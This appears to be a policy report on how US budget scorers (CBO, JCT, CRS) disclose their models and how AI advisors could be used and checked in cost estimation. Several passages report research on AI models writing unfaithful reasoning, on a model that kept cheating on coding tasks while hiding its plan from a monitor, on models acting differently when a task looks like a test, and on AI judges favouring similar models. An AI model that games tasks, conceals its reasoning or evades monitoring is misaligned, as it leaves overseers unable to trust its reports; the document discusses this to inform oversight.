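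The newsletter also supports an idea from Matt Jensen, who directed an open-source policy centre at the American Enterprise Institute. Under his proposal, CBO would publish enough about its confidential data for outsiders to build artificial records with similar properties. They could then run the whole program, look for coding errors and see how much each assumption matters. They still wouldn't get the official number, because they wouldn't be using the real taxpayer records.

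An auditor with legal access could inspect the real records. According to the House Budget Committee's *Top Moments* (2025), members pressed Swagel on an independent audit in November 2025, and he was willing to explore one. The audits Brady describes would examine CBO's software and modelling tools but not criticise particular estimates. Rauh and his colleagues want a permanent ombudsman, who would certify that the scorers withhold only what the law protects. An ombudsman seems more useful than a single audit because the models change every year.

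### The tax committee's model

The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) disclose much less, although their estimates often make up the largest part of a score. Liberty Lens Econ's *(Un)Conventional Tax Scoring*, written by critics, gives the fullest account of the staff's practice.

JCT's main model of individual taxes uses confidential taxpayer records, and its staff wrote it in FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s. The program handles mechanical choices, such as whether a taxpayer would owe less by claiming the standard deduction or itemising. Staff estimate many other responses separately, such as how many people will claim a new credit, and add a dollar amount to the program's result. JCT says that building these responses into the program could slow it down and make errors harder to find. Keeping them separate also means that a leaked copy of the program would not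 reveal the whole estimate.

The most important undisclosed number is probably the elasticity of taxable income, which measures how much reported income changes when taxpayers keep a different share of each extra dollar. JCT cites studies with values between 0.1 and 1.0, but it doesn't publish the values it uses and, according to the newsletter, won't provide them on request.

The revenue estimate varies widely across that range. Suppose someone has $1 million of income in the top bracket, and Congress raises the top rate from 37 to 39.6 percent. If the taxpayer changes nothing, the government gains $26,000. But the taxpayer now keeps 60.4 cents of each extra dollar instead of 63, which is about 4 percent less. With an elasticity of 0.1, income in that bracket falls by about 0.4 percent and the government gains about $24,400. With an elasticity of 1.0, income falls by about 4 percent and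 the gain is about $9,700.

JCT's values are probably near the low end because they leave out changes in how much people work, which belong in a dynamic estimate. For dynamic estimates, JCT combines three models of the economy and chooses their weights for each bill. It does not publish a method for choosing the weights. There is no evidence that staff pick them to get a particular result, but outsiders could not detect it if they did.

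Rauh and his colleagues call JCT a "black box", which is a fair description here. Publishing a table of elasticities by income group would take little work and reveal nothing about any individual taxpayer. The Show Your Work Act doesn't cover JCT, so Congress would have to extend the bill to get such a table.

### What outsiders did with open code

CBO's CapTax model estimates how federal taxes affect the return on new investment. After CBO released the code, the Budget Lab at Yale used it to build its own open model, which estimates how policy changes would affect revenue and tax burdens. Representative Lloyd Smucker cited this when he asked CBO why it didn't publish everything. Swagel says CapTax has only a few users, mostly at research groups such as the Tax Foundation and Brookings, but that their questions have led CBO's staff to improve it.

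In 2026 the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises members of Congress, began using two open tax models, the Budget Lab's Tax-Simulator and the Policy Simulation Library's Tax-Calculator. CRS uses them to give congressional offices unofficial estimates while a bill is still being developed and JCT may not have scored it yet. In July, CRS's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* (2026) compared the two models' results for the same 11 tax changes.

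| Change from 2026 | Tax-Simulator, ten-year revenue ($ billion) | Tax-Calculator, ten-year revenue ($ billion) | Approximate gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the top income tax rate to 39.6 percent | +459 | +465 | 1% |
| Cut every income tax rate by 2 points | −2,894 | −2,927 | 1% |
| Tax capital gains and dividends like wages | +2,827 | +2,772 | 2% |
| Cap the state and local tax deduction at $10,000 | +155 | +164 | 5% |
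| Remove the earnings cap on Social Security tax | +2,402 | +2,862 | 20% |
| Raise the income thresholds for the investment income tax | −65 | −79 | 23% |
| Double the state and local cap for couples and keep the higher caps permanently | −528 | −651 | 23% |
| Cut the top capital gains rate from 20 to 18 percent | −220 | −122 | 44% |
| Apply the investment income tax to active business owners | +322 | +501 | 56% |
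| Pay the child-care credit to families who owe no tax | −20 | −7 | 62% |
| Raise the business-income deduction from 20 to 25 percent | −199 | −67 | 67% |

The two models agree closely on simple changes to broad tax rates and much less on provisions that depend on details of business or investment income. Both start from an IRS sample of 2015 tax records, which modellers have to update and fill in where information is missing. The sample doesn't directly report the business information that determines the business-income deduction, so each group had to estimate it, and their results differ by a factor of three.

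Because the code is open, CRS could often see why two estimates differed. For the Social Security change, the two estimates of extra payroll tax are close, at $2,814 billion and $2,900 billion. But the Budget Lab assumes that employers who pay more payroll tax will pay their workers less, so income tax revenue falls by $412 billion. Tax-Calculator leaves that effect out and shows a fall of only $37 billion. CBO and JCT make an assumption similar to the Budget Lab's, so the Budget Lab's figure is the better guide for a member trying to guess the official score.

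A reader could easily pick the wrong explanation for why the two models' estimates of the capital gains cut differ. Tax-Simulator assumes that investors sell more when the rate falls, which recovers some of the lost revenue, while Tax-Calculator assumes no response. That should make Tax-Simulator's cost estimate lower, but it is $98 billion higher. CRS concluded that the gap comes from the underlying data and would widen if both models assumed the same response.

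Close agreement between models can also mislead. CRS used both open models to estimate the revenue the government gives up in 2026 by taxing capital gains and dividends at lower rates, and got $291 billion and $290 billion. JCT, which has newer and confidential records, estimated $252 billion, and the Treasury estimated $172 billion. Someone who saw only the first two estimates might take their agreement as confirmation, even though both models used the same old data file.

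Both models also project about 9 percent less individual income tax over the decade than CBO's published baseline, mainly because they leave out items such as taxes on estates and trusts. This gap matters less than it seems because a policy's estimated effect is the difference between a run with the policy and a run without it, so items missing from both largely cancel out.

Even these models are not open to everyone. Users have to get the 2015 file from the IRS because CRS isn't allowed to share it. Tax-Calculator also works with a public survey, but that produces different estimates.

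### Writing around a published model

Congressional offices already use their knowledge of the scoring rules to secure a favourable score before they unveil a bill (National Taxpayers Union, 2024). With the full model on their own computers, drafters could also find its mistakes, test thousands of versions of a bill, and pick the one whose score benefits most from those mistakes, without CBO or anyone else knowing.

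Rauh and his colleagues answer that gaming happens anyway, through repeated requests to rerun an estimate after small changes. They expect openness to reduce those requests and to help outsiders fix the weaknesses that drafters exploit. They are right about the requests, but each one takes an analyst's time and shows the analyst what the drafter is trying to do. A drafter with a private copy of the model can test changes without involving an analyst at all.

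Megan McArdle made a different case for secrecy in Bloomberg View's *A Transparent CBO Would Be a Pointless CBO* (2018). She argued that CBO can restrain Congress because people treat its score as "The Number". In its early years, CBO put the cost of a health bill by Senator Ted Kennedy at about three times his own office's figure, and he had difficulty disputing it. She predicted that if CBO opened its models, research groups would each run their own version and politicians would quote whichever result they liked.

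Her other example weakens the argument. She thought CBO had for years exaggerated the effect of the requirement to buy health insurance, which made its estimate of the savings from the 2017 repeal improbably large. Republicans used those savings to help pay for tax cuts. They found the weakness despite the secrecy because it was visible in CBO's published results, and the secrecy may have delayed the correction.

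On balance, scorers should publish their large assumptions. This would help a bill's opponents spot tricks as easily as it would help its sponsors devise them, and the sponsors usually have better access to the scorer already. The case for releasing a complete, up-to-date model is weaker while Congress is writing a bill that depends on it. CBO could release a major score and the version of the model behind it on the same day, and review the bill's final text for provisions whose only apparent purpose is to exploit the model.

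### Rival estimates of the same law

CBO says it can rarely compare its cost estimates with anyone else's, because few other organisations focus on federal costs. Very large tax bills are an exception. Rauh and his colleagues think JCT's secrecy helped to create the groups that now score these bills, including the Budget Lab and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, and they object that checking an estimate shouldn't take "millions of dollars and an army of economists".

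For the House version of the 2025 law, Penn Wharton's conventional estimate was about $0.4 trillion higher than CBO's. Like CBO, Penn Wharton expected economic effects to add roughly another $0.4 trillion to deficits. The Tax Foundation, a research group that favours low tax rates, expected growth to recover nearly $1 trillion, almost a fifth of the cost of the final law's main tax provisions. White House economists forecast a recovery more than twice as large for the Senate version.

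These estimates cover different versions of the law, so the comparison is rough, but the forecasters disagreed much more about growth than about the rest of the bill. A member of Congress who saw only CBO's figure could easily miss how much depended on growth.

Rival estimates are useful as long as none of them can replace the official score at the sponsor's request. According to congress.wiki (2025), a bill that Representative Claudia Tenney introduced in March 2025 would let the chair of any House committee except Appropriations replace CBO's estimate under the budget rules with one from any of the ten largest accounting firms registered with the US audit regulator. CBO would then no longer have to produce its own estimate. The bill has not advanced.

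Supporters of letting committees use private firms can point out that CBO has more requests than it can handle and that the firms have specialists CBO lacks. But the firms have corporate clients with an interest in tax bills, and a committee chair who can choose among ten firms and CBO will be tempted to look for the lowest estimate. A firm that gave high estimates would soon get fewer requests. If Congress wants help from private firms, the Budget Committees could assign one at random and require that its estimate and CBO's both be published before the vote. Any committee that commissions outside estimates should have to publish all of them.

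### Looking inside an AI advisor

Outsiders can inspect more of an AI advisor than of a human analyst. They can read its instructions, the logs of what users asked and which documents the system opened, and the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy.

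Readers can learn much less from a model's published weights than from published code. A programmer can find the line in Tax-Calculator that sets the top tax rate, but nobody can reliably identify the weights that led a model to predict that half of eligible parents would use free preschool. Researchers can sometimes identify and alter the internal patterns that represent a concept. Open weights are valuable mainly because outsiders can run their own tests without the developer's permission.

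The written reasoning is much easier to follow, and it looks like the explanation in a CBO cost estimate, but it may leave out what produced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, even when it was wrong, and they wrote plausible justifications that did not mention the pattern.

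Later models that reason at length before answering had the same weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanation in 25 percent of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Developers have since replaced both models, and current models could have higher or lower rates.

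In budget scoring, the hint might be a committee chair's remark that a bill should cost about $3 billion. An operator can have the advisor score the school meals bill many times with the remark and many times without it. If the remark changes the average score and the written reasoning doesn't mention it, outsiders shouldn't rely on that reasoning to learn why the advisor chose a figure. Human experts may also be unaware of what influenced them, but an operator can't test them this way because they can't forget the remark and start again.

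Training a model to write more acceptable reasoning could make the problem worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down the plan. A developer who penalised every partisan remark in a scorer's reasoning might likewise remove the remarks without removing the slant.

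It is safer to have the advisor write its assumptions into a short program or spreadsheet that calculates the total, so that outsiders can check the score directly. A reader may never learn why the advisor assumed 50 percent for preschool enrolment, but can see that figure, compare it with the evidence and recalculate the cost at 70 percent.

### Getting the same answer twice

CRS recorded the exact version of each tax model it used, so another analyst with the 2015 file should be able to reproduce its figures years from now. This may be impossible with a commercial AI model, because the developer can change or withdraw it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested how well the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 could tell whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84 percent to 51 percent, although users saw the same product name.

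Fixing the model version does not always make its answers repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports sending one prompt to the same model 1,000 times with its randomness setting at zero and receiving 80 different answers. The server processed requests in groups, and changes in group size slightly altered how it rounded its calculations. After the researchers rewrote the software to prevent this, all 1,000 answers matched, though the model ran more slowly.

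A legislature that wants reproducible scores should therefore require that fix and have its audit office keep a copy of the model, the software, the instructions and every document the advisor consulted. If a developer will not let its model leave its servers, the contract should require the developer to keep the old version running for as long as anyone may need to challenge a score. JCT may be secretive about its FORTRAN program, but it controls the program and can rerun old versions.

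### When several models agree

An operator might check one AI advisor by asking four others. This works well only if the models make different mistakes, and the evidence suggests they often make the same ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. On four-option questions, two models picking wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models also tended to share errors across developers.

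These were test questions with known answers, and nobody has published a similar study of budget estimates. The same mechanism should still apply, because developers train their models on much of the same text. That text may include the same studies of preschool enrolment and CBO's own estimate of $109 billion. If five models produce estimates near that figure, they may just be repeating it.

Suppose each of five models typically misses the true cost of a bill by $10 billion. If their errors are independent, the average of the five will typically miss by about $4.5 billion. If the models share half of the variance in their errors, the average will typically miss by about $7.7 billion, which is less accurate than the average of two independent models. Adding more models with the same shared error would not bring the typical miss below about $7 billion.

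Using one model to review another's score has a related weakness, since the reviewer may approve a bad assumption because it would have made the same one. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models acting as judges gave better marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

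Disagreement between models is still useful. If four put a bill at $20 billion and one at $60 billion, a person should find out which assumption explains the difference, as CRS did with the Social Security estimates. Agreement deserves less weight unless the estimates rest on different evidence. To check an AI advisor's score of a tax bill, an operator would do better to run a microsimulation model with recent tax data than to consult another chatbot. For a preschool bill, an analyst could ask the states whether they intend to join, which five models trained on the same studies can only estimate.

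## Handing parts of the work to an AI system

Analysts at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) already use AI, but mostly for tasks that support scoring. CBO formed an AI working group in April 2023, let staff experiment with ChatGPT from that July, and began evaluating GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that November. All its staff now have access to two secured commercial platforms, which they use for tasks such as writing computer code and documentation and summarising draft legislation.

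### What CBO has kept back

Representatives Glenn Grothman and Addison McDowell asked the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) about a much larger step, an AI platform trained on the agency's data and models that would give informal cost estimates to congressional offices and perhaps the public. CBO replied in January 2026 that it had not yet considered building one. The main obstacle was a lack of skills and money, since CBO would need data engineers, AI engineers and cybersecurity experts, and then a budget for computing, updates and user support. It also worried that the platform might reveal confidential data. It offered to draw up a plan if Congress first decided who would use the platform and for which kinds of proposal.

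Committee staff can get confidential estimates while they write a bill, but other members of the same committee may have to vote without seeing any. An AI platform for producing estimates would help those members most, though it would also let sponsors search for the draft whose estimate errs most in their favor.

CBO's plans leave little room for such a project. In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations* (2026), Swagel asked for 11 new posts in 2027, including three for cybersecurity and information technology but none specifically for AI. CBO has initial rules for its own use of AI and is still developing fuller ones. The Library of Congress, by contrast, asked for $5.4 million for its own AI platform, partly to analyse legislative data for CRS, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

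In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates said that a national AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet, and of the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies, from January 2026. That October, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board. Membership of a cabinet or board is a poor model for how a scoring office should use AI, because members give views on the whole decision, including what the government should want. Giving the system a vote is worse, because SKAI can't lose its job or be sued for voting carelessly, as a human director can. A scoring office can instead decide, for each task, whether to hand it to an AI system and who is responsible for the result.

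### The backlog

CBO's backlog gives it a reason to hand more work to AI. Swagel told senators in April 2026 that he hoped AI tools would let CBO "get deeper into the backlog and satisfy more members", Roll Call reported.

Since then the backlog has grown. CBO (2026) published 263 cost estimates between January and March, up from 166 in the previous quarter, but the number in preparation rose from 270 to 282. Bureaucracy Times' *CBO's Backlog of Congressional Cost Estimates Surges 40% in Six Months* (2026) reports that it had reached 395 by the third quarter, even though CBO had completed more estimates than in the second quarter. At the pace of early 2026, clearing 395 estimates would take about four and a half months if no new bills arrived.

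The backlog will probably shrink in January 2027 whatever CBO does, because bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends, so the drop would not be evidence that AI helped. A better measure of AI's effect is how long bills wait between committee approval and their score, compared with the wait at the same point in the previous Congress.

An AI system can draft an estimate in minutes, but an analyst then has to check it. Suppose an estimate takes ten hours by hand and checking an AI draft takes four. If the draft fails the check, the analyst starts again.

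| AI drafts that pass the check | Average hours per estimate |
| --- | --- |
| 90 percent | 5 |
| 50 percent | 9 |
| 3 percent | 13.7 |

At the lowest pass rate, the AI system makes the backlog longer. That rate comes from a trial of bill summaries rather than scores. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which summarizes bills for Congress, tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that less than 3 percent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Legis1, a legislative news service, puts the number of summaries at 3,000.

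The result is weak evidence about the best current models, because CRS did not name the ones it tested and some were probably two years old by the time of the hearing. Even a summary that falls short of CRS's standards can save time if an editor can fix it faster than they could write a new one. CRS plans to spend 12 months comparing five AI tools, including ChatGPT and Claude, which should be a fairer test.

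After the failure, Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that CRS staff had broken the work of summarising a bill into steps to see where AI could help. They started with identifying which bills were about to reach the floor, so that analysts could work on those first. Mistakes in this modest task are easy to notice because the House schedule soon shows which bills the tool missed.

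### Dividing the work

Scoring can be split up in the same way. The table lists six tasks and the failure to expect from an AI system on each.

| Task | Likely failure | How it would show | Who signs off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding laws, data and studies | Misses an amendment or cites a study that doesn't exist | A reader looks up every reference | The analyst |
| Summarising the bill | Leaves out a definition that changes who qualifies | A second analyst lists the costly clauses before reading the summary | The analyst |
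| Writing code | Runs smoothly but calculates the wrong thing | Results differ from cases worked by hand | A colleague who can program |
| Choosing assumptions | Repeats a familiar figure, or one the user hinted at | The figure has no evidence behind it, or moves when the request is reworded | The head of the unit |
| Producing the final figure | Gives a total that doesn't follow from the assumptions | A colleague reruns the calculation and gets another number | The director |
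| Explaining the score to legislators | Sounds too certain or supplies a new, unchecked figure | The transcript differs from the published estimate | The analyst who made the estimate |

Code is the best place to start, because an analyst can test it against answers worked out in advance. Suppose the cargo fee in the school meals bill begins on 1 January 2027. The government's financial year starts in October, so the fee applies for nine months of the first year and should raise $1.125 billion, not the full-year $1.5 billion. An AI system might easily write a program that counts a full year. The program would run without an error message and overstate revenue by $375 million, but an analyst who had worked out the first year on paper would see the mistake at once.

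Assumptions can't be checked against a known correct answer. An AI system can collect the evidence on preschool enrolment and calculate the cost at 50, 60 and 70 percent, which would save an analyst days of work. But the analyst should still choose the figure, and write down why, before seeing how each one changes the total. Otherwise the analyst may pick the one that gives a convenient score. The head of the unit should approve the few assumptions where a mistake or bias would do the most damage.

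Once those are fixed, the final figure should come from an ordinary program that anyone in the office can rerun, not from the model's arithmetic.

Offices will probably be most tempted to automate the task of explaining scores, which looks harmless but can lead to new, unreviewed estimates. If a legislator asks a chatbot what the bill would cost if the meals began a year later, any figure it gives is a new score that no analyst has seen and that may appear in a speech that afternoon. The system should quote only from the published estimate and its supporting file, and pass any request for a new number to an analyst.

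Sign-off does not catch errors if the person signing has not read the work. In June 2026 an amendment summary submitted to the House Rules Committee contained the phrase "Claude responded". FedScoop reported that the amendment's sponsor, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, said "most staff" use AI. Anyone who had read the summary carefully would have removed the phrase, so an invented figure in the same text would probably have gone unnoticed too.

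### An acceptance test

Before an office relies on an AI system for assumptions or whole estimates, it should test the system on bills whose results it knows. Public benchmarks cover only fragments of the job, so the office will have to build the test itself.

Anyone testing an AI system on past laws should first choose laws with measurable effects, such as the revenue from a new fee or the number of people who joined a programme. They should fix the list, and the results that would count as a pass, before running anything. For each law, they should then assemble a file of what the official scorers could have known on the day they published: the text, the baseline, and the available data and studies. The AI system should work from that file without internet access.

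The model may still produce the right figure from memory instead of estimating it. The training data for a 2026 model probably includes news reports about what a 2014 law cost. To check for this, the tester can give the model only the law's name and ask for the score and the outcome. If it gets either nearly right, that law belongs in a separate group. The tester can also change the bill, for example by doubling a benefit, and see whether the estimate changes by a sensible amount.

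An invented test of six laws shows why the groups matter. All figures are costs in billions of dollars.

| Law | Did the model know the outcome? | Official score | AI score | Actual cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rural clinics | Yes | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Crop insurance | Yes | 15 | 19 | 18 |
| Housing grants | Yes | 30 | 33 | 34 |
| Job training | No | 20 | 24 | 17 |
| Port repairs | No | 8 | 5 | 9 |
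| Child-care credit | No | 25 | 20 | 31 |

Only three of the six laws test how well the AI system would score next year's bills, because it already had information about the other three. It failed that test, missing by an average of $7.3 billion, more than twice the official scorers' $3.3 billion. On the three laws it had information about, it missed by only $0.7 billion, which lowered its average over all six to $4.0 billion, close to the official scorers' $3.2 billion.

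The test also needs the column of actual costs. If the office compared the AI system only with the official scores, it would mark the system down on housing grants even though the system's figure was closer to the actual cost. It would also give full marks to a system that copied every official score. Where nobody knows a law's actual cost, the office can check individual assumptions against later data instead.

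Six laws are far too few for a real decision. If scores are typically off by 20 percent in either direction, chance alone would move the average error over 64 laws by about 2.5 percentage points. A test of that size could detect a consistent bias of five points or more, but would probably miss a two-point bias. No office has 64 recent laws with clear outcomes that a current model has never read about. The best substitute is to have the AI system score new laws as they pass, seal the estimates, and open them when the spending data arrive. This takes years, and the developer will have replaced the model by then, but the results would show whether systems of this kind tend to err in one direction.

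In the meantime, the office can run the AI system alongside its analysts on live bills. The analysts must commit to their own figures before they see the AI system's, because otherwise the trial will partly measure how readily they defer to it. Using live bills also helps because models may behave differently when a task looks like a test, and a routine request for a cost estimate is less likely to look like one.

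Suppose the two agree on 470 of 500 bills over six months. Senior staff should examine the 30 disagreements to find out who was right each time, and also a random sample of, say, 50 agreements. If they find one shared mistake in that sample, there may be about nine among the 470, though a single case makes for a very rough estimate. Offices are likely to skip checking the agreements, because a bill looks finished when everyone agrees on it.

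After that, the office could let the AI system draft the simplest kind of estimate and have an analyst approve each one. Most cost estimates are for small bills, so this alone might shorten the queue. The office should repeat the tests on every new version of the model before anyone uses it.

### Invented sources

AI systems sometimes invent sources, a failure with no close precedent in the scoring offices. CBO's analysts have misjudged how people would respond to a law, but the disputes over their work have not been about invented studies. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee for a report to Australia's employment department, after an academic found that the report cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model.

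In May 2025, the news site NOTUS found that a presidential commission's report on children's health cited several studies that did not exist. The Washington Post found traces of OpenAI's software in the citations. The administration blamed formatting problems and did not say whether the writers had used AI. Congressional staff told The Philadelphia Inquirer that chatbots occasionally invent bills.

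Invented references are fairly easy to catch, because a simple program can check that each one exists, and every office should run that check. Real sources that do not support the claim are more dangerous, because someone has to read them to find the error. If an AI system assumes that 60 percent of parents will use free preschool and cites a real study that found 40 percent, the bill's estimated cost will be 50 percent too high. A figure with no source, in one cell of a large spreadsheet, may be the hardest to find. The office should therefore require a document and page number for every input that matters, and the analyst who signs off should open the document.

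### Bills that arrive broken

AI also changes the bills that scorers receive. In August 2026 Politico reported that staff and outside groups were sending bills written with Claude and ChatGPT to the House Office of Legislative Counsel, which turns members' ideas into legal text. One person who had advised the office on the technology said its attorneys spent longer fixing such drafts than they would have spent writing from scratch (Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*). The complaints were that the drafts used wrong terms, gave incorrect citations and missed details (Moon, 2026, *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*).

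The office was already stretched. It prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024, and members introduced 10,564. It had 78 attorneys in 2025, so the same workload would mean nearly 200 bills a year each. Gizmodo reported that requests in 2025 were 72 percent higher than in 2023. Both years were the first of a new Congress, so the electoral cycle does not explain the rise. AI may not explain much of it either, because Republicans had just won the White House and both chambers and had plenty of bills to write. The claim about repair time also rests on one anonymous adviser, though Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked in or with the office.

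The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is better protected from a flood of bills because it must score only those that a full committee approves. Its informal work has no such filter. CBO reviews thousands of proposed amendments and says it already spends more time than before on technical help while committees are drafting. At least one Republican aide uses Copilot to write appropriations amendments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

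A small drafting error can produce a large error in a score. Suppose an AI-drafted version of the school meals bill cites the wrong subsection and raises payments for breakfasts as well as lunches, at an extra $1 billion a year. Unless the analyst notices and asks the sponsor, the published score will be $10 billion higher over ten years than the score for the intended bill. An AI system could help by comparing the text with a short statement of what the sponsor wants and listing the differences. Members' offices should send that statement to the drafting attorneys anyway, because one page explaining the aim is probably more useful to them than forty pages of plausible legal text.

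### Confidential drafts

Members show CBO their unfinished bills because CBO keeps them private. In autumn 2025 CBO learned that an intruder had accessed some of its emails. Swagel told Congress that CBO had secured its systems and expected to commit more than $7.1 million to cybersecurity in 2026, almost a tenth of its budget. Congress provided an extra $2.75 million, which did not cover the whole cost. CBO planned to shrink from 274 staff in March to about 268, so the breach also left fewer people to score bills.

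An AI advisor would hold even more valuable material than an email account. Its logs could contain every version of a tax bill, the questions each party asked about it and the compromises each was considering. A trader, a foreign government or the other party would pay for that information. Staff can also leak a draft by accident. Free versions of AI chatbots are not closed systems, as Legis1 points out, so congressional staff are not allowed to use them for confidential material, but an aide with a deadline may do so anyway.

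An office needs the logs to detect gaming and to investigate pressure on the scorer, but an intruder would look for them first. A workable compromise is to keep the scores and the number of drafts indefinitely, and to store the text of the drafts separately, encrypted, for a fixed period. Each party's material should have its own encryption key, so that one stolen password does not expose everyone's material.

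Confidential data can also leak through the answers. Someone could work out a drug's secret price without seeing CBO's model by asking an AI advisor what it would cost to cover one million doses, then two million, and dividing the difference by one million. Neither question looks suspicious on its own. A human analyst might recognise the pattern and refuse the second request. An AI system might too, unless the user spread the questions over several weeks and accounts. For a platform open to the public, the only dependable protection is to leave the confidential data out and accept less accurate estimates.

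### Keeping people who can check the work

All these checks assume that the office still employs people who could do the job without AI, and Congress has little expertise to spare. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) places the drafting office's troubles in the context of a long decline in Congress's ability to make policy through its own institutions. Stan reports that the office has 59 percent more attorneys than in the Congress of 2019–2020, but that their average experience has fallen by 22 percent and 58 percent of them have served less than ten years. Fast hiring explains much of that fall, so it isn't evidence that AI weakens skills. Still, many of the people repairing AI-drafted bills are fairly new to the work.

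Some evidence from medicine suggests that skills fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the system, doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before its use became routine and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed, and scoring a bill is very different from watching a screen. But the doctors were experienced, and the decline appeared within months.

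Scoring offices that delegate work to AI could gradually run short of experienced staff, because junior analysts learn by doing the tasks that AI does best. CBO has been making more use of assistant analysts, who move between topics and help senior colleagues when demand rises. Someone who has spent two years reading bills, cleaning data and writing code will notice when an enrolment rate looks wrong. If an AI system takes over those tasks, CBO could keep producing estimates for years with its present senior staff, then find that nobody is ready to replace them. It would also have trouble coping if the developer withdrew the model.

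CBO could guard against this by having analysts score a random tenth of bills without AI, including some difficult ones. At the 2025 rate, that would be about 78 estimates a year. The AI system would score the same bills separately, which would also continue the acceptance test. This would take analysts' time while hundreds of bills are waiting, and members whose bills were sampled might complain about the delay. The office should keep the sample anyway, and junior analysts should score a good share of the bills in it.
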